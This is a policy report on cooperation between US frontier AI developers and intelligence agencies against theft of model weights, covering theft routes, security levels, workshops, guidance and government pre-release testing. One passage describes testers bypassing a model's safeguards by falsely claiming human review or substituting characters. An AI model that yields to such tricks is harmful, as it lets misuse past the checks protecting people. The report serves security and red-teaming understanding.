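# How US frontier AI developers and the intelligence community work together to protect AI models

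## AI companies, intelligence agencies and the theft of model weights

The US companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier AI developers, include Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Each stores the finished product of its training runs in very large files called model weights, which foreign intelligence services have good reason to want. The US intelligence community, the agencies that collect and analyze intelligence for the government, knows a great deal about how those services steal. Since 2023, the developers and the agencies have worked together through workshops and published guidance, and since 2026 also through voluntary testing and partnership programs.

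### What a thief gains

An AI model is a very large mathematical function. During training, computers gradually adjust billions or trillions of numbers in that function, called weights, until the model gives good answers. A much shorter description, the architecture, specifies how the weights fit together. A thief who has both, and enough chips to run them, can use the model as the owner's customers do, but without the owner's filters and monitoring.

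Stealing a model's weights is attractive partly because the thief skips training and pays only to run the model. The research organization RAND (2024) cited estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model of that period cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), an AI Frontiers commentary on unreleased models, estimated that the largest training runs were approaching $1 billion by August 2025. Runs of that size also need chips that US export controls aim to keep from rival states.

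A company cannot recover stolen model weights, because the thief takes a copy and can duplicate it at will. The company could cancel a stolen password or patch a faulty program, but weights run on any suitable machine without contacting their owner. RAND counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two. Meta's language model spread online in 2023, and the chief executive of the French developer Mistral confirmed a leak in January 2024.

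Thieves can also target research secrets, such as how a model is designed. An engineer can memorize a model's architecture and leave with it, as RAND pointed out, and many more people need to know the architecture than need to read the weights. In 2023 a hacker with no known ties to a foreign government got into OpenAI's internal communications and learned how its researchers design models, according to AI Frontiers. A rival who learns a method this way still needs the data, chips and months of training that stolen weights would make unnecessary. But a good method stays useful for the next generation of models, while newer models will overtake the one whose weights were stolen.

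Distillation copies some of a model's abilities without breaking into the developer's systems or obtaining the weights. The copier opens accounts, asks the model a large number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Urwin (2026) reports in *America's Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began working together against distillation in April 2026. In September 2026, Anthropic named Moonshot and DeepSeek among the Chinese laboratories it accuses of copying its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026).

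*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's digest, relays Anthropic's reasoning that tighter checks on customers and better defenses against distillation make it harder to get unrestricted use of a model by other means, so stealing the weights becomes comparatively more attractive. Companies are now tightening those checks, which suggests that demand for the weights will grow.

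### Routes to the weights

RAND interviewed 32 experts and reviewed records of real attacks, then listed 38 ways to gain access to model weights. Attackers had already used the vast majority of these methods somewhere.

Hacking usually starts with a stolen password or a flaw in ordinary software. The 2022 breach of LastPass, a company that stores people's passwords, began with a flaw in a media program on an employee's personal computer. A patch for it had existed for more than two years. Better-funded attackers use zero-days, which are flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about. RAND warned that the price of breaking into a system, say $500,000 for a flaw in a web browser, is a misleading measure of its safety against states. A state that has already paid for its tools can use them on one more target at little extra cost.

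Insiders may act for money, under threat, or because a foreign service steered them into the job. RAND's experts agreed that insiders were a serious danger but disagreed about the remedy. Some insisted that a company cannot secure its weights unless it cuts the number of people with access to the low tens. Others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Much of the disagreement depends on the tools researchers use, because the number of people with access matters less if the software lets them run a model but not copy it.

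An AI company's security depends on every vendor and code library it relies on. In April 2026 an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors at data-labeling firms had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that lets a program send requests to a model. The key gave them access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, for roughly two weeks before Anthropic found out. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning of it, and the contractors took no weights, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

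Attacks that rely on physical access range from planting a device to an armed break-in. RAND's examples include a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a computer, and the interception of signals that leak from electronic equipment. Companies that rent their computers leave most physical security to the cloud provider, while those that build their own sites are responsible for it themselves. Anthropic added the physical security of data centers to its public goals in October 2026, as its own construction increased.

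Securing one of these routes does not protect the others, so a company with excellent software defenses can still have its model weights stolen through a careless supplier.

### How long a theft takes

Weights have one property that favors the defender: they are big. The time needed to copy them over a network is

time in seconds = (number of weights × bytes per weight × 8) ÷ (bits per second)

where the 8 converts bytes to bits. Take a model with 2 trillion weights at one byte each. The file is 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. A connection of 10 gigabits a second, unremarkable inside a data center, moves it in 1,600 seconds, about 27 minutes. At 10 megabits a second, the speed of a slow home connection, the same file takes 1.6 million seconds, about 18.5 days. Storing each weight in two bytes doubles both times.

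In the fast case, an alarm that reaches a person after half an hour is too late, while in the slow case the security team has two and a half weeks to notice a steady, unauthorized flow of data. This is why there is interest in capping how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Anthropic listed such a cap first among ten controls in its February 2026 risk report, and claimed only that it makes copying files of several terabytes slower and easier to detect.

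A cap on network speed does not make theft impossible. If the cap applies to each connection separately, a thief who opens ten connections can finish in under two days. A thief who sends only one megabit a second may pass for ordinary traffic, but this takes about 185 days, and by then the owner may have a better model. Network limits also do not stop someone from carrying the weights out on a storage drive. RAND's experts argued heatedly over rate limits. Some called them an incredibly useful tool that barely hinders legitimate work, while others called them both ineffective and harmful to it. The arithmetic supports the first group as long as someone is monitoring the traffic, because a cap only gives the company more time to recognize the theft.

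### Five security levels, and where companies stand

RAND sorted defenses into five security levels by the kind of attacker each should stop. Each level includes the measures of those below it.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | A measure that enters at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who strike at random | Login with more than a password |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights on servers only, never on staff laptops |
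| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Access only through software that hinders copying |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | Limits on outgoing data built into the hardware |
| SL5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | Storage on a network with no link to the outside world |

The same country can be the attacker at both SL4 and SL5, depending on how badly it wants the weights. For SL4, RAND had in mind operations that a top cyber power can mount more than 100 times a year, and for SL5, the handful that such a power puts ahead of everything else. Outsiders can only guess whether a foreign government would give stealing a leading AI model's weights that priority.

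In mid-2024, RAND wrote that nobody could yet reach SL5 and that confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted or isolated even while a chip processes it, was not ready for everyday use. Those remarks are now dated. A year later, Google described its security for Gemini 2.5 as aligned with SL2, according to AI Frontiers.

Evidence for 2026 is thin and comes mostly from one company. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary from that year, puts frontier developers at broadly SL3 but gives no source, so the estimate is best read as an informed guess. Anthropic's February report was more specific. It described protection against most non-state attackers and listed those it did not claim to stop: state programs that target the company specifically, about ten non-state groups with comparable means, and sophisticated insiders, meaning people who have lasting access to the systems that process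 weights or can request temporary access.

RAND's SL3 is supposed to protect against insiders, so that exclusion means Anthropic claimed less than SL3 on this point. But its employees' devices run only software that the company has approved in advance, a measure RAND places at SL4. A single score hides these differences, and an attacker will look for the weakest protections.

Six months later, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* still stated that no frontier developer, including Anthropic, met the bar for stopping state attackers with novel chains of zero-days. The claim about Anthropic is better supported than the claim about its rivals, which it cannot inspect. The public version again listed ten controls and withheld caveats on six of them, without indicating which six. Withholding the caveats is sensible because they would help attackers, but it leaves outsiders unable to tell how good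 the controls are.

In its safety roadmap, as of October 19, 2026, Anthropic aims to complete a strong majority of a list of security improvements by July 1, 2027. It has also prototyped how its main work would run under extreme security, on systems cut off from outside networks. Most of the effort went into measuring how much productivity staff would lose, and the company postponed the corresponding physical controls in favor of other work. Other developers publish less. *Closing the AI Security Gap* found some signs that OpenAI was taking similar steps but little public detail.

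### Who does what in government

A private AI company's own security staff guard its network. Six federal bodies are relevant to protecting AI models, but none of them routinely guards company networks.

The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, intercepts foreign communications, breaks codes and protects the government's most sensitive computer systems. Its contact point for industry is the AI Security Center, which the agency opened in 2023 and renamed the Super Intelligence Security Center in 2026. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) recruits human sources abroad and has no police powers at home. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), only parts of which belong to the intelligence community, investigates foreign spies, hackers and thieves of trade secrets inside the United States, and its agents can seek warrants and make arrests. The Director of National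 Intelligence coordinates the community and sets its priorities but does not direct each agency's daily operations.

The other two are civilian offices outside the intelligence community. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security, defends civilian federal networks, publishes warnings about attacks in progress and advises the owners of critical infrastructure such as power grids. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, tests AI models. AI Frontiers described this testing in 2025 as voluntary, with companies letting the center examine models for national security risks before release.

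Suppose a foreign service recruits an engineer at an AI company. A CIA source abroad might hear of it, or the NSA might intercept a message that mentions it. The case would then pass to the FBI, which can investigate the engineer and approach the employer. If the plot involved a new hacking technique, CISA could warn other firms, and CAISI could help judge what a thief might do with the model. The Director of National Intelligence would already have had a say in how much effort the agencies put into watching for such plots. Every handover takes time, and at each one somebody must decide how much the next party may know. The company is told last, and few of its staff have the clearances needed to hear the details. This procedure cannot stop a theft that takes 27 minutes unless the warning arrives before the copying starts.

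### What each side lacks

The agencies' main asset is nonpublic knowledge of attackers. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A company that plans its defenses from published incidents therefore sees only the operations that were exposed, and will underestimate the rest. US agencies also have experience carrying out attacks. RAND cited a *Washington Post* report, based on leaked documents, that they conducted 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011. AI Frontiers concluded that no private company can match the government's expertise in defending against states.

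AI companies have the models, the records of who accessed them, and the people who understand both, while the government has too little of all three. Companies use their most capable systems internally for months before release, and never release some of them. AI Frontiers found policymakers "flying blind" on these systems, unable to track what the models can do or check how well companies protect them. An intelligence officer may know that a foreign service is interested in a certain company but not know which of its models would do the most harm if stolen. The company's security team can see a suspicious login but cannot tell whether it is the work of a petty criminal or the start of an intelligence operation.

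Pooling what AI companies and intelligence agencies know has wide support among people who work on the problem. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society, who ranked possible improvements by importance. They put a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage by states first, and better sharing of threat intelligence and incident reports second. The paper also calls for government to share classified intelligence with the companies, on the grounds that no company can handle state attackers alone. Three of its twelve authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI companies and governments, and the paper discloses that the firm could profit from some of the recommendations. This is a reason for caution about the paper's advice on testing and auditing, but much less so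 about its advice on intelligence sharing, which Irregular does not sell.

AI companies and intelligence agencies find it hard to arrange an exchange of information even when both want one. In an international review of AI safety, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found that most efforts to manage the risks of AI remained voluntary, although a few jurisdictions were starting to write some practices into law. In the United States, a company that opens its systems to the government shows its secrets to officials who may later regulate it or buy from its competitors. An agency that passes on a warning may expose its source.

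## Workshops and voluntary guidance, 2023 to 2025

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) contains one of the few published descriptions of early contact between AI companies and US intelligence agencies, as part of a fictional scenario. It says that the two sides had held some workshops and roundtables and that voluntary standards had multiplied, but that there was otherwise only "limited engagement". Some people were discussing closer arrangements, but nobody had yet built a strong partnership.

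The passage introduces a scenario in which a foreign state steals the weights of a future model, probably with an insider's help. The paper calls its scenarios merely illustrative and cites no meeting, date or participant. It does seem to reflect the real situation in mid-2024, since it compares the security of actual companies and puts Google, Microsoft and Meta ahead of OpenAI and Anthropic. The passage is therefore best read as four policy researchers' impression of that situation. The public record from 2023 to 2025 supports most of it, though the government also imposed one reporting duty on developers, and the NSA had begun to form a few closer partnerships.

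### The companies' promises of July 2023

On July 21, 2023, the White House announced voluntary commitments by seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The third of the eight commitments, set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), dealt with theft. Companies agreed to treat the weights of unreleased models as core intellectual property, limit access to people whose jobs required it, run a program to detect insider threats, and keep the weights in "an appropriately secure environment".

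Each company could decide for itself what these words meant. The commitment did not limit how many people could have access, and no common scale existed for "appropriately secure", because RAND did not publish its five security levels until 2024. The commitment also applied only to models more powerful than any already released, so it did not cover the weights of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to guard those weights anyway, so this gap may have made little difference.

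Companies agreed to work toward sharing information with governments about safety risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. These topics did not include break-ins, and no agency promised in return to warn the companies about foreign spies. However, Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, cite the White House adviser Anne Neuberger as saying that the government had already given leading AI companies cybersecurity briefings. Her statement supports the claim by Wasil and colleagues that the government and the companies were meeting, and suggests that the meetings began at least a year before their paper.

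No one in government was responsible for checking whether companies kept their commitments. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to do so in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, using what the 16 signatories had published by the end of 2024. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. Three were about model weights: whether a company described its cybersecurity for weights, whether it had a program to detect insider threats, and whether it limited access to the relevant staff. Two researchers scored every answer separately, and the whole team settled disagreements.

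Companies did worse on weight security than on any other commitment. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three tests, and only Anthropic disclosed an insider threat program. The paper gives the average score as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. Only the lower figure matches the individual results, since five companies together earned 8 of the 48 possible points.

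These scores measure disclosure, which is a poor proxy for security. A company may guard its weights well and publish nothing about it for security reasons. Some signatories, such as Palantir, hardly develop models of their own. But at least one company met each test, so the others could probably have disclosed more without harm. The low scores show that, 17 months after the first companies signed, the public still could not tell whether most signatories had kept their promises.

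All 16 companies belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was called until 2025, but Wang and colleagues found no evidence that members passed nonpublic information to the government through it. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with government, because they had separate agreements that let the institute test their models.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 also required developers of the most capable models to tell the government how they protected their development work against physical and digital attack, and who owned and possessed the model weights. As Wasil and colleagues describe the rules, companies had to report their defenses but did not have to meet a security standard. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. The voluntary commitments remained in place, with no more enforcement than before.

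### The breach OpenAI kept to itself

A hacker broke into OpenAI's internal communications in 2023 but did not reach the systems where the company builds and keeps its models. Executives told the board, and told employees at a company-wide meeting that April. They decided against a public announcement because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners, according to *OpenAI's Internal AI Details Stolen in 2023 Breach, NYT Reports* (Insurance Journal, 2024), a Reuters summary of *New York Times* reporting. They did not inform federal law enforcement because they believed the hacker was a private individual. Fortune (2024) specifies that the FBI was among the agencies not informed.

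The public learned of the breach in July 2024. By then OpenAI had signed the White House commitments, and three weeks earlier it had joined federal agencies to practice responding to an attack on an AI system.

OpenAI's decision can reasonably be defended, since the hacker got no weights, the commitments did not yet exist, and a company spokesperson told Fox Business that OpenAI had found and fixed the underlying flaw. But OpenAI concluded on its own that the hacker did not work for a foreign state, then used that conclusion as its reason not to consult the people best able to check it. A company can rarely tell this alone, and a state's hacker may pose as an amateur. Some OpenAI employees were less sure, and feared that a government such as China's could steal the company's technology in the same way.

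The incident shows that government briefings to industry did not guarantee any reports in return. The FBI would have accepted a report from OpenAI, but the company had no duty to make one and saw no need to. One incident, known through press reports, cannot establish how other companies behaved.

### The NSA's AI Security Center

On September 28, 2023, NSA director General Paul Nakasone announced the AI Security Center, which gave AI companies a specific office to deal with at the agency. An NSA study had already identified the theft and sabotage of AI models as a major national security challenge. The center became part of the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, where the agency already worked with private firms, according to SecurityWeek's *National Security Agency is Starting an Artificial Intelligence Security Center*. Nakasone said the center would help industry "understand the threats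 against their intellectual property", The Record reported.

Nakasone wanted the center to help AI companies, but also to promote safe use of AI in the government's most sensitive systems and among defense contractors. Much of its published work has been for the government and contractors. His successor, General Timothy Haugh, returned to the companies' needs in September 2024, when he named protecting intellectual property as one of the areas where the center could be most useful, according to Clark in *AI Security Center Keeps DOD at Cusp of Rapidly Emerging Technology*.

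The center's 2026 name, the Super Intelligence Security Center, follows a government-wide change in terminology. President Trump signed an executive order on September 29, 2026, to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026).

The best public account of how the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center works with frontier developers comes from Kristina Walter, who took charge of the center in June 2024. That September, she told The Washington Times (2024) that the NSA was forming a small number of partnerships with frontier companies, focusing on "quality over quantity." The agency would share what it knew about states that attacked or misused AI so that the companies could disrupt the activity, and it planned to publish joint advisories with them. Walter declined to name the companies.

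By comparison, the Collaboration Center had enrolled more than 1,000 cybersecurity companies in about four years. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, however, so a few partnerships could cover all of them. The progress of those partnerships matters more than their number, and Walter described them as still taking shape a year after the center opened.

An NSA colleague, Jami Wise, described at the same conference what a mature partnership could do. The agency knew that hackers were targeting a capability offered by one of its partner companies. It bought one of the devices for its experts to examine while working with four companies to reduce the danger. An AI company could benefit in the same way if the NSA learned that a foreign service was exploiting a flaw in data center software. Neither official gave an example involving an AI developer.

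Companies had reasons to hesitate, because working with a spy agency might attract more attacks or unknowingly help the agency's own hacking. Walter rejected both worries, saying that foreign states were already targeting these companies and that the partnerships had no role in US offensive operations. Partners could do what they wanted with the information they received. Outsiders have to take the assurance about offensive operations on trust, because the same agency does both defensive and offensive work.

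Walter's account is the main correction to what Wasil and colleagues had described two months earlier. An effort more ambitious than workshops had started, but it was small and voluntary, and outsiders could not see what it produced. The president did not issue a memorandum on such partnerships until June 2026.

### Rehearsing an attack

CISA organized the most fully documented of the early meetings, a four-hour tabletop exercise at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia, on June 13, 2024. More than 50 specialists from companies and from US and foreign governments talked through how they would each respond to an imaginary cyberattack on a system that used AI. CISA described the event as the federal government's first exercise of this kind with private companies.

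OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services and Scale AI took part, along with several security firms. The NSA, the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence also sent people, so this was a meeting between a frontier developer and the intelligence community, the kind that Wasil and colleagues mentioned without naming any. CISA's list of participants does not name Anthropic, Google or Meta, but it ends with "other leading technology firms", so they may have attended.

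The exercise had modest, practical results. Clayton Romans, the CISA official in charge of the partnership that ran it, told Axios that it helped CISA and the companies learn whom to contact on the other side when something went wrong (*Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*, 2024). Knowing this in advance matters because, in a theft that takes half an hour, a security team that must first look for the right official will be too late to stop it.

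Romans also spoke to CyberScoop about "establishing the lexicon" with companies new to the field. The term "AI incident", for example, can mean that someone has attacked an AI system, or that something an AI system built is in danger. The first may call for cutting off access to a model, and the second for repairs at a customer's site. If a company and an agency use the term differently, they can lose hours before they notice.

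A second exercise brought in companies that were building AI into critical infrastructure. Participants worked with a draft playbook of procedures for sharing information during an incident, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. Testing a draft on its intended users is a sound method because they can find missing steps before an emergency occurs.

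CISA published the finished playbook in January 2025. It covers what companies can report about an attack on an AI system and how CISA passes those reports on. Reporting remained voluntary, so if the playbook had existed in 2023, it would have given OpenAI clearer instructions for reporting its breach but would not have required the company to follow them.

The exercises also had a broader subject than stolen weights. CISA's stated goals refer throughout to incidents involving an AI-enabled system, which could be a manipulated chatbot at a power company as well as a theft from a frontier developer. These goals do not address the fact that a company cannot recover stolen weights. CISA did not reveal the details of the first scenario at the time, which is normal practice.

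### Guidance for the companies' customers

The AI Security Center released its first guidance in April 2024. It wrote NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) together with CISA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Its advice on weights is demanding:

- store weights in an isolated part of the network, with their own tight restrictions
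- require two people to approve access, so that no employee can reach the weights alone
- encrypt the files and keep the keys in a separate, tamper-resistant device
- switch off communication hardware that the storage system does not need, and guard against signals that leak from the equipment

A frontier developer that followed all of this guidance would be much harder to steal from. But the agencies wrote the document for organizations that run AI systems built by someone else, and the NSA (2024) named defense contractors and the owners of national security systems as the main audience. The document refers readers to earlier guidelines for advice on designing and developing AI.

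The section on weights is therefore an odd fit, because it suits developers best and they were not the main audience. Many customers use a frontier model over the internet and never hold its weights. Others run a model whose weights are public, and have little reason to protect them unless they have trained the model further on private data. Another passage did put some indirect pressure on developers by telling customers to require a threat model from them, meaning an account of who might attack the system and how.

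The guidance's explanation of why weights matter follows, almost word for word, a passage in an interim report that RAND published in 2023. This suggests that, on this point, the NSA was passing on what outside experts had already written rather than secret knowledge. The agencies cleared the document for unlimited distribution, so the foreign services it was meant to stop could read it too.

In May 2025 the center and its partners, this time without Canada, issued guidance on the data used to train and run AI systems. It covers the risks from insecure data suppliers, data that attackers have deliberately corrupted, and data that gradually stops resembling the real world. It recommends digital signatures, which reveal tampering, and records of where each piece of data came from. The guidance is mostly about sabotage and reliability and has little bearing on the theft of weights. The NSA (2025)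 again addressed AI users, especially in defense, and "encouraged" them to adopt the practices. Neither document placed any obligation on frontier developers.

### What workshops can and cannot do

Meetings and guidance do some things well with very few resources. The exercise in Reston took an afternoon, and afterward officials and company staff knew whom to call. Rehearsal is especially valuable because hardly anyone in the field has handled a real case. A company can also join a workshop without exposing its systems or accepting a new regulator, which makes it easier to agree to take part. Closer partnerships may well need this stage, because agencies and companies rarely share secrets with people they don't know.

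Passing secrets is much harder in such a setting. The most useful warnings an agency could give are specific, such as that a foreign intelligence service is trying to recruit a particular company's staff or has a working attack on a program the company uses. Because such a warning can expose its source, no agency could safely give it to a room of more than 50 people from over a dozen companies and several governments, even if some of them held clearances. The select partnerships that Walter described were better suited to sharing these warnings, but even an informal partnership needs cleared staff and a secure place to talk.

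Workshops also cannot verify a company's security. Officials in a tabletop exercise hear what the company says it would do, but they cannot check whether its alarms work or how many employees can copy the weights. The written White House commitments gave officials no way to check these things either. Wasil and colleagues recommended resident inspectors partly for this reason. The companies that volunteered for workshops had not agreed to inspectors, who would be more intrusive.

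The third weakness is turnover. Contacts depend on individuals, and several of the officials involved soon left their posts. Nakasone left the NSA within months of founding the AI Security Center and later joined OpenAI's board. President Trump dismissed Haugh in April 2025. Jen Easterly, the CISA director who opened the exercise in Reston, left with the change of administration in January 2025, days after the playbook came out. A departing official may take useful knowledge to a company, as Nakasone presumably did, but this does not replace a working relationship between the company and the agency. Walter said in September 2024 that the Collaboration Center had not dealt with Nakasone as a member of OpenAI's board.

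A written playbook reduces this loss because a newcomer can read the procedure. But a security chief has to trust an official before reporting an embarrassing breach to them, and a playbook cannot create that trust between people who have never met. Companies have no duty to report, and no permanent staff are assigned to each company, so every new pair of contacts has to build that trust again.

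## Government testing of unreleased models

Since 2024, some developers have let government experts test models before release. Most of the known testing takes place at CAISI. A June 2026 executive order created another channel, in which the NSA director decides which models need closer examination. Officials who test a model learn what a foreign intelligence service could do with a stolen copy, which they could not learn from a workshop. Formally, companies may decline both kinds of testing.

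### CAISI's agreements with five developers

CAISI announced its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. MeriTalk reported that CAISI later renegotiated both to fit the Trump administration's priorities. On May 5, 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Meta was not among the five developers, although SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) concluded that every major US frontier developer was now taking part.

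The agreements let CAISI examine a model before release, assess it again afterward and do research with the company. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that were still unreleased, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement by its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The total may also include released models, so it is unclear how many unreleased ones CAISI has evaluated.

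Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with weakened safeguards or none. An ordinary customer who asks a model to break into a power company's network should be refused, but the refusal doesn't show whether the model could do it. Testers can find out by using a version without safeguards. Their results are also a reasonable preview of what a thief could do with the model, because someone who holds the weights can retrain it until it stops refusing.

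Testers also look for weaknesses in the safeguards. In earlier work with Anthropic, they got past the model's safeguards by claiming that a human had already reviewed a request, or by substituting characters in the text. Anthropic then fixed these flaws, according to SecureWorld.

Intelligence agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security specialists from across the government that CAISI convenes. Evaluators from other agencies may join the tests and regularly give feedback through the group. NIST did not name the agencies, but the agreements also allow testing in classified settings, which suggests that some participants work with classified information. For example, an agency could keep a hacking technique secret from the company while checking whether the company's model can reproduce it.

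Companies gain from this expertise. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said that companies could not carry out tests tied to national security on their own, Cybersecurity Dive reported. They also have commercial motives. Ronald Lewis of the security firm Black Duck told SecureWorld that taking part shows cooperation with the government and stimulates demand for security products.

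CAISI has no permanent basis in law, so a later administration could close it or change its purpose. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, moved across the country and gave up Anthropic shares to become its director, but the administration pushed him out after four days over his ties to Anthropic. His removal may discourage other researchers with experience at a frontier developer, who are the people best able to do this work.

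Outsiders also have little basis for judging the tests. Devin Lynch, a former White House cyber official, argued in May that CAISI should publish what it tests for, since an assessment is only as good as its assumptions about attackers. The government has since become less open about the testing. NIST removed its announcement of the May agreements from its website, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In June, officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they carried out the new executive order, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report based on unnamed sources and relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

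### The order of June 2, 2026

The administration had begun to reconsider its hands-off policy after Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos was too good at finding software flaws for a public release. On June 2, President Trump signed the order, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to set up a testing process, in consultation with other offices. It works as follows:

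1. The agencies develop a classified benchmark, a set of tests that measures how well a model can hack. They also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model still in development meets the threshold. The NSA director decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.
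3. If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. Early access is meant to help them strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

Under the order, the 30 days come before a model's release to trusted partners, though press accounts often describe them as a period before public release. If a developer plans to give a model to trusted partners on September 1 and to the public on October 1, the government could have access from August 2, 60 days before the public. The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer could offer a week and still be within the framework.

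An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days, but Trump rejected it out of concern for innovation, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). The shorter period delays companies less in a fast-moving market, but leaves little time to resolve any disagreement between testers and developers over how dangerous a flaw is or how to fix it. The order contains no procedure for disputes still unresolved on day 30.

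The choice of the NSA director is unusual. The law firm Ropes & Gray pointed out that an intelligence agency rather than a civilian standards body makes the final decision about a commercial product. Developers may be unable to tell in advance whether a model will pass the threshold, and the public cannot comment on the criteria. There is good reason to keep the tests themselves secret, because attackers could use them to measure and improve their own tools. But the secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the NSA treats competing companies alike.

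The NSA is nevertheless better equipped for this job than the alternatives. Measuring a model's hacking ability takes people who know how skilled hackers work, and the agency employs many. The Brennan Center reported that CISA had lost a third of its staff under Trump and judged that the Treasury lacked the expertise to lead. The NSA largely escaped staff cuts.

The order left CAISI's role uncertain. Four weeks earlier, NIST had described the center as industry's main point of contact for testing commercial AI. Section 3 of the order mentions the Commerce Department only as one of the offices to consult. A company with an unreleased model could now go to CAISI, the NSA or both. Gizmodo described a fight inside the White House over who should review the most powerful models. CAISI looks at national security risks in general, while the order's benchmark covers only hacking.

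### How the framework took shape in August

On August 3, a White House official said that the agencies had finished the framework by the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Staff from a larger group of companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, went through it with officials the next day.

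The White House decided to show the framework only to participating companies. The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework, which covers matters such as confidentiality and the choice of partners. Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, quoted Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who objected to secret rules for such an important technology. The secrecy also left companies outside the process unable to prepare for it and allied governments unsure whether they could qualify as trusted partners, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

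The three companies that saw the draft made a joint request that the government not interfere with A/B testing, in which a developer compares versions of a product by giving them to different groups of users. The White House agreed, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*, which cited Politico. The concession matters because such tests can give outsiders access to an unfinished model before a government review is over. It also suggests that the largest developers had some influence over the framework, while smaller ones saw it only once it was complete.

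The framework leaves out open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, reported the exemption for US companies on August 5. The exemption makes sense for preventing theft, since nobody needs to steal weights that are already public, but it is much harder to justify in a program concerned with hacking. A developer can withdraw a closed model that turns out to be dangerous but cannot recall published weights, so only a test before release could prevent the damage. The exemption may matter little while closed models remain better at hacking, but if open models catch up, the review will miss the releases that are hardest to reverse.

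Five Democratic senators, including Mark Warner and Adam Schiff, wrote to the administration on August 3 to ask for a public framework. They wanted to know who would decide that a model was a national security risk, whether independent experts would be involved, and how a developer could appeal. The White House had still not published the framework as of September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

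The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* argued that the administration had used its regulatory power to play companies off against each other and punished AI companies for limiting the use of their technology. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the government later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

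The NSA wanted to see more than the few models likely to pass the threshold. "We want access to all the models," Tim Kosiba, the agency's deputy director, said at a conference in Maryland on August 27. He said the agency was talking extensively with frontier developers but did not name them, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*.

"Access" could mean that the NSA uses a model through the company's own service, runs a copy on government computers, or receives a model to test. Kosiba was speaking partly about the agency's wish to use AI in its own work, so the remark is weak evidence that the NSA intends to inspect every model before release. Defense One also found nothing in the remark to show that the voluntary program was fully operating or that any company had submitted a model through it.

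### How voluntary the testing is

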